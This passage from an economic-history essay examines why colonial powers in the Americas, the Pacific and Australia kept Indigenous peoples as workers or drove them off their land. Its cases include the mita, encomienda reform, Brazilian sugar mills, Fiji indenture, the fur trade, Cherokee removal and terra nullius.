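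Carpio and Guerrero used the 2011 electoral roll and a boundary design like Dell's, and found about 37 percent fewer surnames in mita districts. Since the same epidemics had struck both sides of the boundary, disease alone is unlikely to explain the gap. They think the loss of population was larger, because the surnames that survived probably had fewer bearers too. But a surname also disappears from a district when a family flees, and many families fled. Parish reports from 1689 show that 52.5 percent of people in a group of districts outside the mita zone had ancestors from elsewhere, compared with 35 percent inside it. Abad and Maurer's doubts about the boundary apply here too, although their own settlement data also show that drafted communities lost more people in the first century before recovering.

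Mine owners had no cheap substitute for these men, because African slaves were expensive and died at higher rates in the highland mines. Even so, an individual owner had little reason to keep a conscript healthy, because the man would leave after a year, and if he died, his village still had to fill its quota. The state lost a taxpayer and a future worker when a conscript died, but the owner who had overworked him did not bear that loss.

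Mexico's labor draft became harsher as people died. After the epidemics of 1576 to 1581, officials had to raise the weekly quotas fivefold to get the same number of workers. Domar's theory predicts this response to scarce labor, but the response did not last. Workers found better jobs in towns and on new farms, rural wages rose, and almost no one was using the draft for agriculture by the time the government abolished it in 1632.

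In Nicaragua, demand for workers elsewhere destroyed Indigenous communities. Spaniards bought war captives from two native kingdoms and shipped them to Panama to build roads. Ship manifests indicate that they transported more than 99,000 people between 1530 and 1536. A 1548 survey found 11,343 tribute-paying households, or at most about 58,000 people. Disease also killed many Nicaraguans, but the slavers had no interest in how many people remained in the country after the sales.

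### Why the Crown wanted living tribute payers

Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held an encomienda, spent decades telling the Spanish court that settlers were killing the people in their charge. His main evidence was the destruction of the Taíno in the Caribbean. His campaign helped bring about the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of Indians and ended the inheritance of encomiendas. When a holder died, his communities would pay their tribute to the Crown instead of to his heirs.

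The reform also served the king, because it promised him revenue and would keep the conquerors from becoming a hereditary nobility that might break away from Spain. In Peru, the encomenderos rebelled against the laws under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the country's conqueror, and in 1546 they killed the viceroy who had tried to enforce them. The Crown had withdrawn the ban on inheritance in 1545, which helped a new royal envoy win over many of the rebels. The envoy had Pizarro executed in 1548.

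The Crown retreated only partially, keeping the ban on Indian slavery and continuing to weaken the encomenderos by slower means. It capped the tribute they could collect, reclaimed grants when they fell vacant and taxed the rest. A surtax that should have raised 700,000 pesos between 1610 and 1631 brought in only 121,547, but a 50 percent tax late in the seventeenth century was more effective. Decrees between 1718 and 1721 abolished most of the remaining encomiendas.

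Batchelder and Sanchez (2012), in *The encomienda and the optimizing imperialist*, doubt that the Crown wanted to preserve its native subjects. They point out that a man with a temporary grant had more reason to overwork people than a slave owner, who would lose the value of a slave who died. Encomenderos repeatedly asked to hold their grants forever, sometimes offering large payments, and the Crown refused. Batchelder and Sanchez argue that the Crown kept the grants temporary on purpose, because people and property in America were costly to defend against rival empires and it gained if settlers quickly turned native labor into silver that could go to Spain.

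The point about incentives is convincing and helps explain why the first years of conquest were so deadly. The claim about the Crown's intentions is less convincing, because fear of a colonial nobility explains the refusals more simply. The claim also fits badly with Toledo's survey in the 1570s, when he sent inspectors across the Andes to find out how much tribute each community could pay and still feed itself.

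Royal courts are further evidence that the Crown restrained settlers when it could. Galán (2024), in *Crown Versus Settler Colonialism in Mexico*, compared villages near the border between two appeals courts. The court in Mexico City had more judges and better protection, while settlers could easily bribe or threaten the one in Guadalajara. Villages under the Mexico City court brought more appeals, almost entirely over property, and native litigants there were an estimated 71 percentage points more likely to win. The average success rate was only 48 percent, so the direction of that estimate is more believable than its size. Galán argues that the Crown protected native land because settlers who seized too much of it endangered the Crown's income.

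### Peoples who paid no tribute

Much of northern Mexico had no tribute system for Spaniards to take over. People lived in small, scattered settlements, many lived by hunting and gathering, and their headmen led by persuasion. Spain placed the Concho people under an encomienda, and one of their chiefs reported that he could hardly fill his quota because his people had fled.

Spaniards found silver near Zacatecas in 1546 and might otherwise have left the region alone. It had almost no settled population, so mine owners attracted workers from elsewhere with wages and a share of the ore. The land was therefore valuable to Spain without the labor of the nomadic peoples who lived there, whom the Spanish called Chichimecas. The Chichimecas attacked the roads to the mines, and Spain fought them for about four decades, enslaving many of its captives. It secured peace in the 1590s largely by giving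 them food, clothing and tools, which had turned out to be cheaper than fighting them.

Spain also struggled to extract labor from the Mapuche of southern Chile, who grew crops but had no king or nobility to deliver it. In an uprising that began in 1598, they drove the Spanish out of most of the land south of the Biobío River. Spain then kept an army on the frontier and negotiated treaties.

East of the Andes, the Mapuche, Ranquel and Tehuelche controlled the grasslands beyond Buenos Aires. They herded and hunted on horseback and drove cattle to Chile to sell, including animals taken in raids on settlers' estates. Spanish officials, and later the government of independent Argentina, sometimes fought them and sometimes gave their leaders livestock and supplies in return for peace.

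By the 1870s, European demand for wool and hides had made this pasture much more valuable. Refrigerated ships would soon carry Argentine beef as well, and Christoph Marx's *Settler Colonies* credits the country's growth partly to this technology. In 1878 the Argentine Congress voted to push the frontier south to the Río Negro. It financed the campaign, known as the Conquest of the Desert, by selling the land in advance at 400 pesos for 2,500 hectares. Julio Argentino Roca, the minister of war, led about 6,000 soldiers to the river in 1879. The government reported that its forces had killed 1,313 fighters and captured more than 10,000 noncombatants. The army then moved into Patagonia, where Sayhueque, one of the last independent leaders, surrendered in 1885.

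Officials sent captives to work as household servants in Buenos Aires, on sugar estates in Tucumán, and in the army and navy, often separating children from their parents. Argentina did use these people's labor, but only far from the land it had taken.

Along with rising land values, Argentina had a security motive of the kind McNamee emphasizes, because Chile also claimed Patagonia. Breech-loading rifles and the telegraph had also made a campaign cheaper. But investors paid for the land before the army had taken it, so they clearly expected it to be profitable without its inhabitants. Ranchers and speculators got much of the land in very large blocks, and sheep and cattle replaced the people.

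## What happened when colonizers imported workers instead?

Sheep and cattle could replace people on the Argentine grasslands, but gold mines and sugar fields needed many workers. Where colonizers could not get enough from the native population, they brought in slaves or contract laborers. Shoemaker calls this "planter colonialism" in an essay for the American Historical Association. In the keep-or-remove formula, imported workers can endanger natives by raising R, the rent that land yields without its inhabitants. But they can also protect natives, because an employer who has other workers no longer needs to force natives into the fields.

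### Replacing the dead in Hispaniola

As governor of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic), Columbus forced the Taíno people to work in fields and mines. By 1510 their number had fallen by nearly 90 percent, mostly from European diseases but also from brutal treatment, according to Saylor Academy's *Enslaved Peoples* (2011). Forced labor in the Spanish colonies added to the deaths, according to a Macmillan textbook, because it left people hungry by keeping them from tending their own crops and separated nursing mothers from their babies.

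Nobody knows how many Taíno there had been. The website Smoke Tree Manor cites the historian Frank Moya Pons's figures of about 400,000 at first, 60,000 in 1508 and 26,334 in 1514. Harvard Medical School describes an ancient DNA study suggesting that only 10,000 to 50,000 people lived on Hispaniola and Puerto Rico combined in the centuries before Columbus. These estimates conflict, since even Moya Pons's figure for 1508 is above the DNA range for both islands. If his figures for 1508 and 1514 are even roughly right, more than half of the remaining Taíno disappeared in those six years.

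The mine owners first looked for replacements nearby. Las Casas wrote that around 1515 they began to bring in people from other islands to replace the dead (reprinted in National Humanities Center, 2006). Many captives died or fell sick on the ships. Investors divided the rest into lots without trying to keep families together. With new captives arriving, mine owners had less reason to keep their workers alive, and the losses spread to people from other islands.

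African slavery on Hispaniola was a response to the Taíno collapse and did not cause it. In 1518 Bernardino de Manzanedo, one of three monks who governed the island, reported that the settlers were begging for African slaves. He supported the request, partly because Africans would relieve the Indians of much of their work. The king allowed direct shipments from Africa that year, but few Taíno were left to benefit. Some had fled to remote parts of the island, and others had married into the colony. Bunk cites an official 1514 survey in which 40 percent of Spanish men had Indian wives.

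A bishop who inspected Cuba in 1544 wrote that Spaniards had once treated the Indians very badly but now treated them better "because they are needed." He was defending forced labor, so he had a motive to describe it kindly. He also wrote that Indians hanged themselves when the Spanish treated them harshly. Still, his explanation resembles what happened in Bohemia, where lords eased their demands on serfs they could not replace.

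### From Indigenous to African slaves in Brazil

The change took longer in Brazil, where Portuguese planters used Indigenous and African workers side by side for decades. *A Commonwealth Within Itself* (Schwartz, 2005) traces it through the records of Engenho Sergipe, a large sugar mill in Bahia. Africans made up 7 percent of the workforce in 1574 and 37 percent in 1591. By 1638 all the mill's workers were Africans or their Brazilian-born descendants.

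At first, the Portuguese bartered with Indians for dyewood. Sugar required much more labor, and men of the Tupinambá and other groups refused to farm because they considered it women's work. Planters captured Indians or bought war captives. They could also hire workers from Jesuit mission villages, but they usually failed to pay them. Smallpox and measles killed thousands of Indians between 1559 and 1563, and many survivors fled inland. Expeditions to capture more were expensive, and in 1570, 1595 and 1609 the Crown passed laws against enslaving Indians. Planters also hesitated to train people who might soon die or run away.

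In 1572 Engenho Sergipe valued an African worker at 25,000 réis and an Indian with similar skills at about 9,000. If both worked equally well, the African had to survive almost three times as long to be worth the price. Planters seem to have expected roughly that difference in survival. *First slavery* (2010) quotes Sebastião da Rocha Pitta, who wrote in 1720 that so many Indian captives died that they were expensive even at the lowest price. Skilled Africans could pay for themselves sooner. In 1548 the manager of another mill reported that he was saving 30,000 réis a year by using an African as sugar master instead of hiring a sugar master from Madeira.

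Few early planters could have afforded a workforce of enslaved Africans. Schwartz argues that cheap Indian labor allowed the industry to grow quickly, and that planters switched to Africans once Indian labor had become expensive enough to make buying them worthwhile.

Planters' need for Indian labor did not protect Indian land. Mem de Sá, governor from 1557 to 1572, waged campaigns around the Bay of All Saints that destroyed native peoples and freed land for grants to colonists, some of whom built mills on it. Most sugar workers at the time were still Indians. A planter could use captives from one people on land taken from another, so he could rely on Indian labor even if a particular Indian community did not survive.

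Engerman and Sokoloff give the Indian share of Brazil's population as 94 percent in 1570, 79 percent in 1650 and 21 percent in 1825. The share fell partly because many Africans and Europeans arrived, so it does not measure how many Indians died. The mill's records also don't show what happened to Indians after planters stopped using their labor. But much of the harm came earlier, while planters still wanted that labor. *Transformation of Indigenous Sao Paulo in the Sixteenth Century* concludes that every labor arrangement the Portuguese tried there hastened the decline of the native population.

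### Selling people away from their land in Carolina

English colonists in Carolina, founded in 1670, profited from native people by selling them overseas. Gallay estimated in *Forgotten Story of Indian Slavery* (2003) that traders exported 30,000 to 50,000 Indians from Charleston, perhaps more. His earlier book gave a range of 24,000 to 51,000, according to Commonplace's review, *The Great Indian Slave Caper*. The range is wide because no colonial government kept records of the trade. Until 1717 Charleston exported far more Indians than it imported Africans. This trade was a small part of Indian slavery as a whole. In Slate's *America's Other Original Sin* (2016), the historian Brett Rushforth estimated that 2 to 4 million Indigenous people were enslaved across the Americas.

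The English relied mostly on native allies to capture people, offering them cloth, beads and guns to raid other groups. Groups that refused to raid risked becoming targets. Colonists kept some captives on their plantations but sent most to places such as Barbados, Antigua and New York, because captives held near home often escaped. Gallay argues that many Indians had developed resistance to disease after more than a century of contact, and he rejects the common belief that they died too easily to be worth enslaving. Captives sold for about as much as Africans, and colonists used the money to set up plantations and buy African slaves.

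A market for captives makes removal more profitable, because the conqueror can sell some of the people removed. In the first example above, keeping 10,000 people earned the conqueror 40,000, while removing them brought in 30,000 in land rent and cost 10,000, for a net gain of 20,000. Suppose the conqueror could also sell half of them abroad for 4 each. Removal would then earn 40,000 as well, and at any higher price the conqueror would earn more by removing people than by keeping them, even though they are productive where they live.

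Slave raiders destroyed the Spanish missions in northern Florida and reached as far as the Florida Keys. Gallay (2019), in *Indian Slavery in Americas*, writes that they nearly emptied Florida of its native people. Carolina's planters did not settle there, since Florida remained Spanish, so the raiders probably wanted profit and an advantage over Spain. The trade removed people from one place to supply labor in another, whether or not anyone had a use for their land.

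Being useful to the English as slave hunters gave the native allies little security. Traders cheated and beat them, and sometimes enslaved them too. In 1715 peoples across the region killed the English traders among them and attacked the colony. This uprising, the Yamasee War, ended the export trade and left Carolina's plantations in ruins. The colonists rebuilt with rice, indigo and African slaves.

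### Indentured workers after abolition

When Parliament abolished slavery in the British Empire in 1833, sugar planters began recruiting workers in India. *A History of Indian Immigration and Settlement in Fiji* (Gillion, 1958) describes how indentured labor, enforced by criminal penalties, spread from Mauritius to British Guiana and the West Indies, and later to Natal, Malaya and the colonies of other European powers. The system sent 1.3 million Indians overseas, according to *Chalo Jahaji*. Humanitarians in Britain and India called indenture a revival of the slave trade, and the authorities banned it for a few years before planters got it restored.

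Employers had paid for the workers' passage and wanted their money back. Gillion adds that migrants would not have stayed on sugar plantations for low wages if they had been free to farm the empty land nearby. Domar explains serfdom in the same way. In Mauritius and the Caribbean, Indians mostly replaced freed Africans, so the effect on native landholders is easier to see in the Pacific.

Planters in Fiji first recruited workers from islands such as the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu) and the Solomons. *Indentured Spaces* (Durgahee, 2021) recounts that recruiters often kidnapped people, a practice known as blackbirding. Queensland, in northeastern Australia, competed with Fiji for these Islanders by offering higher wages. There they grew sugar on land that settlers had taken from Aboriginal people, often by killing them. A planter with enough Islanders could profit from that land without employing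 any of its former owners, so he lost nothing by keeping them off it.

### Why Fijians kept most of their land

Fiji's planters also relied on Islanders, at first mainly to grow cotton and coconuts. Before Britain annexed Fiji in 1874, the planters could get Fijian workers too. The government of the chief Cakobau sold them prisoners, including people who had not paid their taxes, and its poll tax drove other Fijians to earn money on plantations. Planters hoped British rule would bring them more Fijian workers.

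Sir Arthur Gordon, who became governor in 1875, did the reverse. He had villages pay their taxes collectively in crops, which gave chiefs a reason to keep their people at home. He also required Fijians to get official permission before signing a labor contract, and he stopped further sales of Fijian land. To keep the plantations going, he proposed bringing workers from India. In 1877 he warned London that without them the government would find it hard to resist pressure to force Fijians into "an involuntary servitude." More than 60,000 Indians arrived between 1879 and 1916.

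The planters objected to this plan. Most were in debt and could not afford the large initial payments for Indians, and they preferred Fijians or Islanders, whom they knew. About two weeks before the first ship landed with 464 people, employers had applied for only 107. Gordon said he wanted to protect Fijian villages, but he also had financial motives, because the British government expected Fiji to pay for itself and a sugar industry would bring in revenue. Still, his stated wish is believable, because he could easily have met the planters' demands by letting them have Fijian workers.

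Britain confirmed European titles to 414,615 acres, about 9 percent of Fiji, including some of the colony's best land. Most of the rest stayed with Fijian communities. Once planters had their land, their main complaint was a shortage of workers. Most estates covered only 200 to 1,000 acres, far less than a sheep farmer would have wanted, so planters had less to gain from clearing Fijians off the rest of the country.

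Fijians were also too strong to conquer easily. They numbered about 150,000 at annexation, against at most 2,000 Europeans. A measles epidemic killed an estimated 40,000 of them in 1875, but Gordon had only one company of British troops and still could not govern without the chiefs. He later wrote that "policy and indeed necessity, pointed in the same direction as right and justice." Ordinary Fijians defended their land as well, and Nicole (2014), in *The People Versus the Commission*, argues that their persistent resistance deserves more of the credit that popular accounts give to Gordon.

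Unlike the settlers in Queensland, who elected their own government, the planters could not vote Gordon out. They attacked him in newspapers and through questions in Parliament, but the Colonial Office supported him. Its senior official wrote that it was giving him a chance to prove he could "govern the natives instead of killing them off." Fijians also remained valuable to Gordon's administration as taxpayers after Indians replaced them as plantation workers.

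The protection had limits, and much of the burden fell on the Indians. *Murmurs of Dissent* notes that Fiji was widely reputed to be one of the world's worst employers of indentured labor. The Fijian population kept falling for about thirty years, although sugar revenue eventually paid for measures to stop the decline. Gillion also thinks keeping Fijians out of the plantation economy left them less prepared to compete later with the Indians' descendants.

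### When replaceability became dangerous

Fiji before and after annexation in 1874 is the best evidence that the government mattered. Cotton prices had collapsed by then and planters were trying other crops, including sugar, but they still wanted Fijian workers. Cakobau's government had helped planters get them, and Gordon's made it harder. But a well-meaning authority also had to be able to enforce its policies. Carolina's proprietors, who were in England, tried to limit trade with the Indians, and the colonists ignored them. Gordon was in a stronger position because he lived in Fiji, had the chiefs' support, and governed too few settlers for them to overrule him.

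Imported labor was most dangerous to native people where settlers wanted their land, could take it easily, and answered to no one who benefited from native people staying on it. All three conditions held in Queensland. In Fiji, however, a governor needed the chiefs' cooperation and the villages' taxes, so he used imported workers to keep planters away from the Fijians.

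## Why did the United States remove peoples it had once traded with?

Across much of North America, the first Europeans to profit from native people did so by buying furs from them, without ruling them or putting them to work. The best pelts come from places with severe winters, where Europeans depended on native people who knew the land. Native hunters caught the animals, carried the skins to trading posts and sold the traders fish and game.

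The most valuable fur was beaver, whose short inner hairs European hatters pressed into felt. For decades the hatters needed "coat beaver," pelts that Native people had worn for a year or more. Wearing the pelts removed the long outer hairs and made the rest easier to felt, so Native people did part of the processing.

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm given a royal charter in 1670, kept unusually complete accounts of the trade. The economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis used them to work out what Native people bought. The company priced goods in "made beaver," the value of one prime pelt. At York Factory, its largest post, the official price was 4 made beaver for a gallon of brandy and 7 for a blanket. In 1740 Native traders there spent 44 percent of their income on guns, powder, knives and other tools, 9 percent on household goods such as kettles, 24 percent on alcohol and tobacco,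 and 23 percent on other luxuries, mainly cloth. The brandy came to at most ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region.

These Native traders bought only goods they wanted, and they played the English off against the French. At Fort Albany, an index of what the Hudson's Bay Company paid for furs stood near 70 until 1731. It rose to 81 the next year, when a French competitor arrived and fur prices in Europe were rising.

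Around the Great Lakes, the French and their Native neighbors also needed each other as military allies. Richard White argued in *The Middle Ground* (1991) that they had to find ways to get along because neither side could impose its will by force. Many traders married into Native communities. Farther south, the main trade was in deerskins. Creek, Cherokee and Choctaw men hunted the deer, women dressed the skins, and traders supplied goods on credit against the next season's hunt.

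In terms of the keep-or-remove formula, this trade brought in income from Native people at almost no cost of control, because the hunters worked for themselves. It also gave traders a reason to want Native people to stay on their land, but only as long as there were animals to hunt.

### How the need for Native partners ended

Carlos and Lewis modeled the beaver population around Hudson Bay with a standard equation from ecology:

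yearly change in population = aX − bX² − H.

Here X is the number of beavers and H is the number that hunters kill. The term aX is the growth the beavers would have with unlimited room, and bX² is the growth they lose to crowding. Hunters can take the largest steady harvest by keeping the population at half its natural maximum. In the simulations, the population stayed near that level until the 1730s. Higher prices then led to more hunting, and the population fell to about half that level. Nobody counted beavers at the time, so the result depends on modern estimates of how fast they breed. But the company's records also suggest depletion. Fort Albany took in about 19,000 pelts a year between 1700 and 1720, and only 3,600 in 1770.

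Native customs let people kill beaver for food on another group's territory, so a hunter who spared an animal might lose it to someone else. This weakened the incentive to conserve.

When beaver became scarce, as it had earlier along the east coast, Native people still owed money to the traders. According to Treuer, in *This Land Is Not Your Land* (2020), Thomas Jefferson proposed luring them into debt so that they would have to pay with land. In 1836 Odawa and Ojibwe bands in Michigan ceded about 13 million acres in a treaty that set aside $300,000 for traders who claimed the bands owed them money. Witgen, in *Indian Country and the Origins of the United States*, adds that many of the white men who profited from such treaties had Native wives and helped negotiate the treaties. Traders who had once depended on Native hunting grounds could now make money when Native people gave up that land.

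Native nations were also losing their military importance. In the 1790s, the United States had little money, almost no army and good reason to fear an invasion from Canada. Carlos, Feir and Redish write in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) that by 1790 the federal government had concluded that it was cheaper to buy Native land than to seize it. In 1792 Jefferson wrote that he would rather send soldiers against settlers who intruded on Indian land than pay for the war they might start. Native nations could still find allies in Britain or Spain then, but Britain stopped supporting its Native allies south of the Great Lakes after the War of 1812 ended in 1815, and Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819.

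The white settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues found that Native land was more likely to pass to the United States in a given decade if a neighboring county had even a few settlers. Some settlers probably moved toward land they expected the government to acquire, so the finding does not prove that settlement caused each transfer. But squatters did press Congress for land, and in 1830 Congress gave them the right to buy 160 acres at the minimum price without bidding at auction.

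In the South, cotton land was the most sought after. According to The Atlantic's 2020 review of Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic*, the Creeks still owned a fifth of present-day Alabama in the 1820s, and the Choctaw and Chickasaw owned half of Mississippi. A federal official remembered the Choctaw as good neighbors who did farm work for low wages. Cotton planters could do without Choctaw labor because they could bring enslaved workers from the older slave states. Alabama's enslaved population more than doubled in the 1830s, to 253,000. By the end of the decade, nearly a quarter of these people worked on land that had recently belonged to the Creeks.

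Treuer retells an incident from the book that shows how differently slaveholders valued the two groups. Slave hunters captured a nineteen-year-old Creek man, realized he was not an escaped slave and so had no value to them, and shot and scalped him.

### Why farms, a constitution and a court ruling did not save the Cherokee

From the 1790s, federal officials urged Native people to farm with plows, attend mission schools and adopt Christianity. Many Cherokees did. By 1828 the Cherokee Nation had a written constitution and a newspaper printed partly in its own script, and its richest families owned slaves. Advocates of removal said there was little sign of economic progress, but *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) found that most Cherokee households produced more food than they needed.

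*A Measure of History* (Gregg 2003) showed that white farms produced much more for the market than Cherokee farms did. But higher output would probably not have protected the Cherokee, because their surplus belonged to Cherokee families and Georgia's planters got no share of it. Good fields, houses and orchards made the land more attractive to anyone who hoped to take it, as did the discovery of gold there.

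In the winter of 1826–27, three southern senators devised a plan to use state law to make Native people leave, as Saunt explains in an interview with the historian Robert Lee. Over the next few years, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi claimed authority over the nations within their borders and denied them legal protection. When a Cherokee woman showed a Georgia magistrate her wounds from fighting off a sheriff who tried to rape her, he told her that the law did not allow Indian testimony.

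Andrew Jackson, who became president in 1829, made removal his first priority. The Indian Removal Act of 1830 let him negotiate exchanges of Native land in the East for land west of the Mississippi. The act was not supposed to override existing treaties, and the exchanges were legally voluntary. The bill passed the Senate by 28 votes to 19 but the House by only 102 to 97. It would have failed without the extra House seats that slave states received because the Constitution counted three-fifths of their enslaved population, who could not vote. After removal, enslaved people replaced Native people on the land.

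The Cherokee challenged Georgia's laws in the Supreme Court. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall called them a "domestic dependent nation," which meant they could not bring the case. Georgia had also arrested Samuel Worcester, a missionary who lived among them, and as a U.S. citizen he could sue. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Court ruled that the state's laws undermining Cherokee sovereignty were unconstitutional. Jackson did not enforce the ruling.

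In 1835 a minority of Cherokees led by John Ridge signed a removal treaty at New Echota. The principal chief, John Ross, and most of the Cherokee Nation opposed it. The Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority.

### What removal cost and who profited

In *Trails of Tears, Plural* (Humanities, 2024), the historian Jeffrey Ostler estimates that the government forced about 88,000 people west of the Mississippi in the 1830s and 1840s. Between 12,000 and 17,000 of them died in the roundups, in detention or on the way. The Atlantic's review puts the deaths at more than 25,000 but does not specify which deaths that figure includes.

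In May 1838 the army began rounding up 19,000 Cherokees. By Ostler's account, about 2,000 died of disease in camps that summer, and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the Trail of Tears or soon after. Gregg and Wishart (2012), in *The price of Cherokee removal*, put the deaths considerably below the commonly accepted total of 4,000. Any count that stops at the end of the journey leaves out much of the harm. The Sauks and Mesquakies of Illinois numbered 6,500 in 1830. The government moved them to eastern Iowa, then western Iowa, then Kansas, and by 1860 only 1,280 were left.

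Some of the deaths resulted from cost-cutting. Private contractors moved people as cheaply as they could. Saunt's *How a Commissary General and His Clerks Dispossessed Thousands* describes an officer who asked for $35 to cover medicine for people he feared would otherwise die on the road. A clerk in Washington rejected the claim as irregular.

Congress budgeted $500,000 for removal, but the government spent about $75 million, according to the New York Times review *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal*. A warning had appeared in 1828, when the Cherokee Phoenix printed an official's estimate that removing the Chickasaws alone could cost $494,750. The $75 million includes the cost of fighting, mainly the 1835–42 war against the Seminoles in Florida. In 1836, removal took up 40 percent of federal spending.

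During the 1830s the government sold Native land for nearly $80 million (R in the formula) at a cost of about $75 million (c), so it gained only about $5 million. Private buyers made larger profits. In the 1840s the land produced 16 percent of the national cotton crop. Investors in New York, Boston and London bought shares in companies that speculated in Native land, and Saunt found no sign that they discussed whether this was moral.

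Gregg and Wishart estimate that taxpayers bore about 44 percent of the total social cost of removing the Cherokee. The largest loss to the Cherokee was land for which they received no compensation. Planters could therefore favor a policy that might have been a bad bargain if they had to pay for it themselves.

### Race, Georgia and national security

Planters had other workers, which explains why they did not need Native labor, but not why Native people were the ones who lost their land. Planters did not need the labor of small white farmers either, and no one proposed removing them. Race largely decided whose property the government would protect. Jackson said removal would save Indians from dying out among a superior people, although the Native population of the East was stable or growing. But racism does not explain why the policy changed when it did, because white Americans had also looked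 down on Native people when they were buying furs from them and needed them as allies.

Georgia's politics help explain the timing of removal. Southern politicians feared that northerners in Congress would block further transfers of Native land and so limit the growth of slavery. One Georgia columnist reminded readers of their rights "to your slaves and to your Indian territory." This explanation overlaps heavily with the cotton explanation, since the same planters wanted both land and political power.

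The government also expelled all or part of the Shawnees, Miamis, Potawatomis, Ho-Chunks and others from parts of the North where no one grew cotton, so neither cotton nor Georgia can explain those removals. The settlers there mostly meant to work the land themselves, so they needed Native labor no more than the planters did. More Native people managed to stay where fewer people wanted the land. In Michigan, only 651 of some 8,000 Native people moved west, which Carlos and colleagues attribute to weaker demand for land with a harsher climate. Some used the money they had received for ceded land to buy land back at public sales.

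Money and party politics also influenced removal. *A Note on Economic Depressions and Native American Opportunities* (Nichols, 2021) points out that expansion was expensive and that financial crises gave Native communities more opportunity to resist it. In New York, politicians in the Whig Party, which opposed Jackson, wanted to tax the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) and confine them to smaller tracts instead of expelling them. These terms were harsh but left many Haudenosaunee in their homeland.

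The security explanation fits the timing poorly. The federal government was most willing to bargain when foreign rivals threatened it, and it turned to mass removal after that danger had receded. White southerners feared that Native people would join enslaved people in a revolt, and that fear may have increased support for removal. Security may also have influenced later settlement policy. Carlos and colleagues cite the economist Douglas Allen's argument that after the Civil War the government used free homesteads to direct settlers toward areas where it considered Native nations a threat. McNamee's theory seems to fit that policy better than it fits the Removal Act.

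### Why the trade lasted around Hudson Bay

The decline of fur-bearing animals did not lead to removal where no one else wanted the land. Hunters had depleted the beaver around Hudson Bay by the 1760s, but no one expelled the Cree who lived there. The Hudson's Bay Company still wanted furs, and few settlers wanted to farm subarctic forest.

Being needed did not guarantee Native people a good price. In 1821 the company merged with its main competitor, and until the late 1840s it was almost the only buyer. It paid hunters in credit that they had to spend at the same post. According to eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century*, the company began paying cash only late in the century, when railroads brought rival traders closer. Still, Native people did not depend entirely on the company. Carlos and Lewis estimate that in the eighteenth century at least three-quarters of their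 work had gone into hunting, gathering and other activities outside the trade.

The old arrangement began to break down after Canada became self-governing in 1867. Canada took over the company's territory in 1870 and began to open its southern prairies to farmers. Its treaties with many of the peoples there transferred land to the government, which was much less interested in furs than the company had been.

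### The destruction of the bison

On the Great Plains, Native people had also sold bison robes, which women tanned by hand. In the early 1870s, tanneries in the East and in Europe began to turn raw bison hides into industrial leather. White hunters could shoot the animals, skin them and send the hides east by rail. The trade in bison skins grew enormously, but it no longer depended on Native labor.

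These hunters and others brought the bison to the edge of extinction in just over a decade. The slaughter also helped the army by depriving its opponents of their main food. In the Buffalo War of 1874–75, the United States subjugated the Cheyennes, Kiowas and Comanches of the southern plains. By the war's end, the southern herds were gone and settlers could move freely into land from central Kansas to central Texas, according to American Heritage's *Prelude To War*.

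The peoples who depended on the bison were once the tallest in the world. In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes*, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) found that those born after the slaughter were among the shortest. Adult height partly reflects how well children eat, so this suggests severe and lasting hunger.

The economic damage has lasted much longer. In the 2022 version of the study, Feir and colleagues found that since the second half of the twentieth century, income per person has averaged 28 percent lower in nations that had relied on the bison than in other Native nations. They point to limited access to credit, which made it harder for people who had lost their main source of income to move away or take up other work. Differences in farm productivity, self-government or the division of reservations into private plots do not explain the gap.

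## Why were Aboriginal Australians driven off their land?

Sheep farming required a lot of grass but few workers. One shepherd could watch several hundred sheep, the animals lived outdoors all year, and their wool kept well on the long voyage to English mills. By the 1830s, wool had made the grasslands of southeastern Australia valuable to settlers who had little need for the labor of the people living there.

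The settlers did need some shepherds, because few sheep runs had fences yet. But Britain transported about 160,000 convicts to Australia between 1788 and 1868, and colonial governments assigned many of them to private employers, who owed them little more than food and clothing. In the keep-or-remove formula, convict labor raised the land rent, R, and left settlers with little to gain from Aboriginal workers. When shepherds left for the gold rushes of the 1850s, some sheep farmers hired Aboriginal people instead, which suggests they could have done the work from the start.

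Fear of the French influenced where Britain founded some coastal settlements, but no rival power threatened the inland pasture. In 1829 the government in Sydney tried to keep settlers within nineteen counties around the town. Settlers drove their flocks past the boundary anyway, and in 1836 the government began selling them licenses to graze there. McNamee's security theory explains little of this movement, which had much more to do with the price of wool.

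### How Britain took the land without buying it

In North America, British and later American governments acquired much of their land by treaty, often on terrible terms. Britain made no treaties in Australia. When the settler John Batman claimed to have made one of his own in 1835, the governor declared it void. The legal historian Stuart Banner, in *Why Terra Nullius?* (2005), writes that British colonial law gave Aboriginal people no property rights, so colonization made the British government the owner of the whole continent.

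Justice Gerard Brennan set out the legal reasoning behind the dispossession in the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). The inhabitants of a country that Britain conquered or received by treaty kept their laws until the king changed them, but British settlers brought English law with them to an uninhabited country. New South Wales had inhabitants, but European lawyers had come to count land as uninhabited if they considered its people too primitive to have laws or a government. The Swiss jurist Vattel had also argued that Europeans could claim land that its inhabitants left uncultivated. In 1889 the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, described early New South Wales as "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law."

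Australians now call this doctrine terra nullius, Latin for "land belonging to no one," but the name became common only recently. In *Error Nullius Revisited*, Connor found perhaps one historian who had used it about Australia before 1977, and only to answer a question from an American professor. He concludes that the doctrine had nothing to do with colonial history. He has a good point about the phrase, but colonists did treat the land as if it belonged to no one. In 1837, a committee of the British Parliament reported that settlers and officials had "utterly disregarded" Aboriginal claims to the land.

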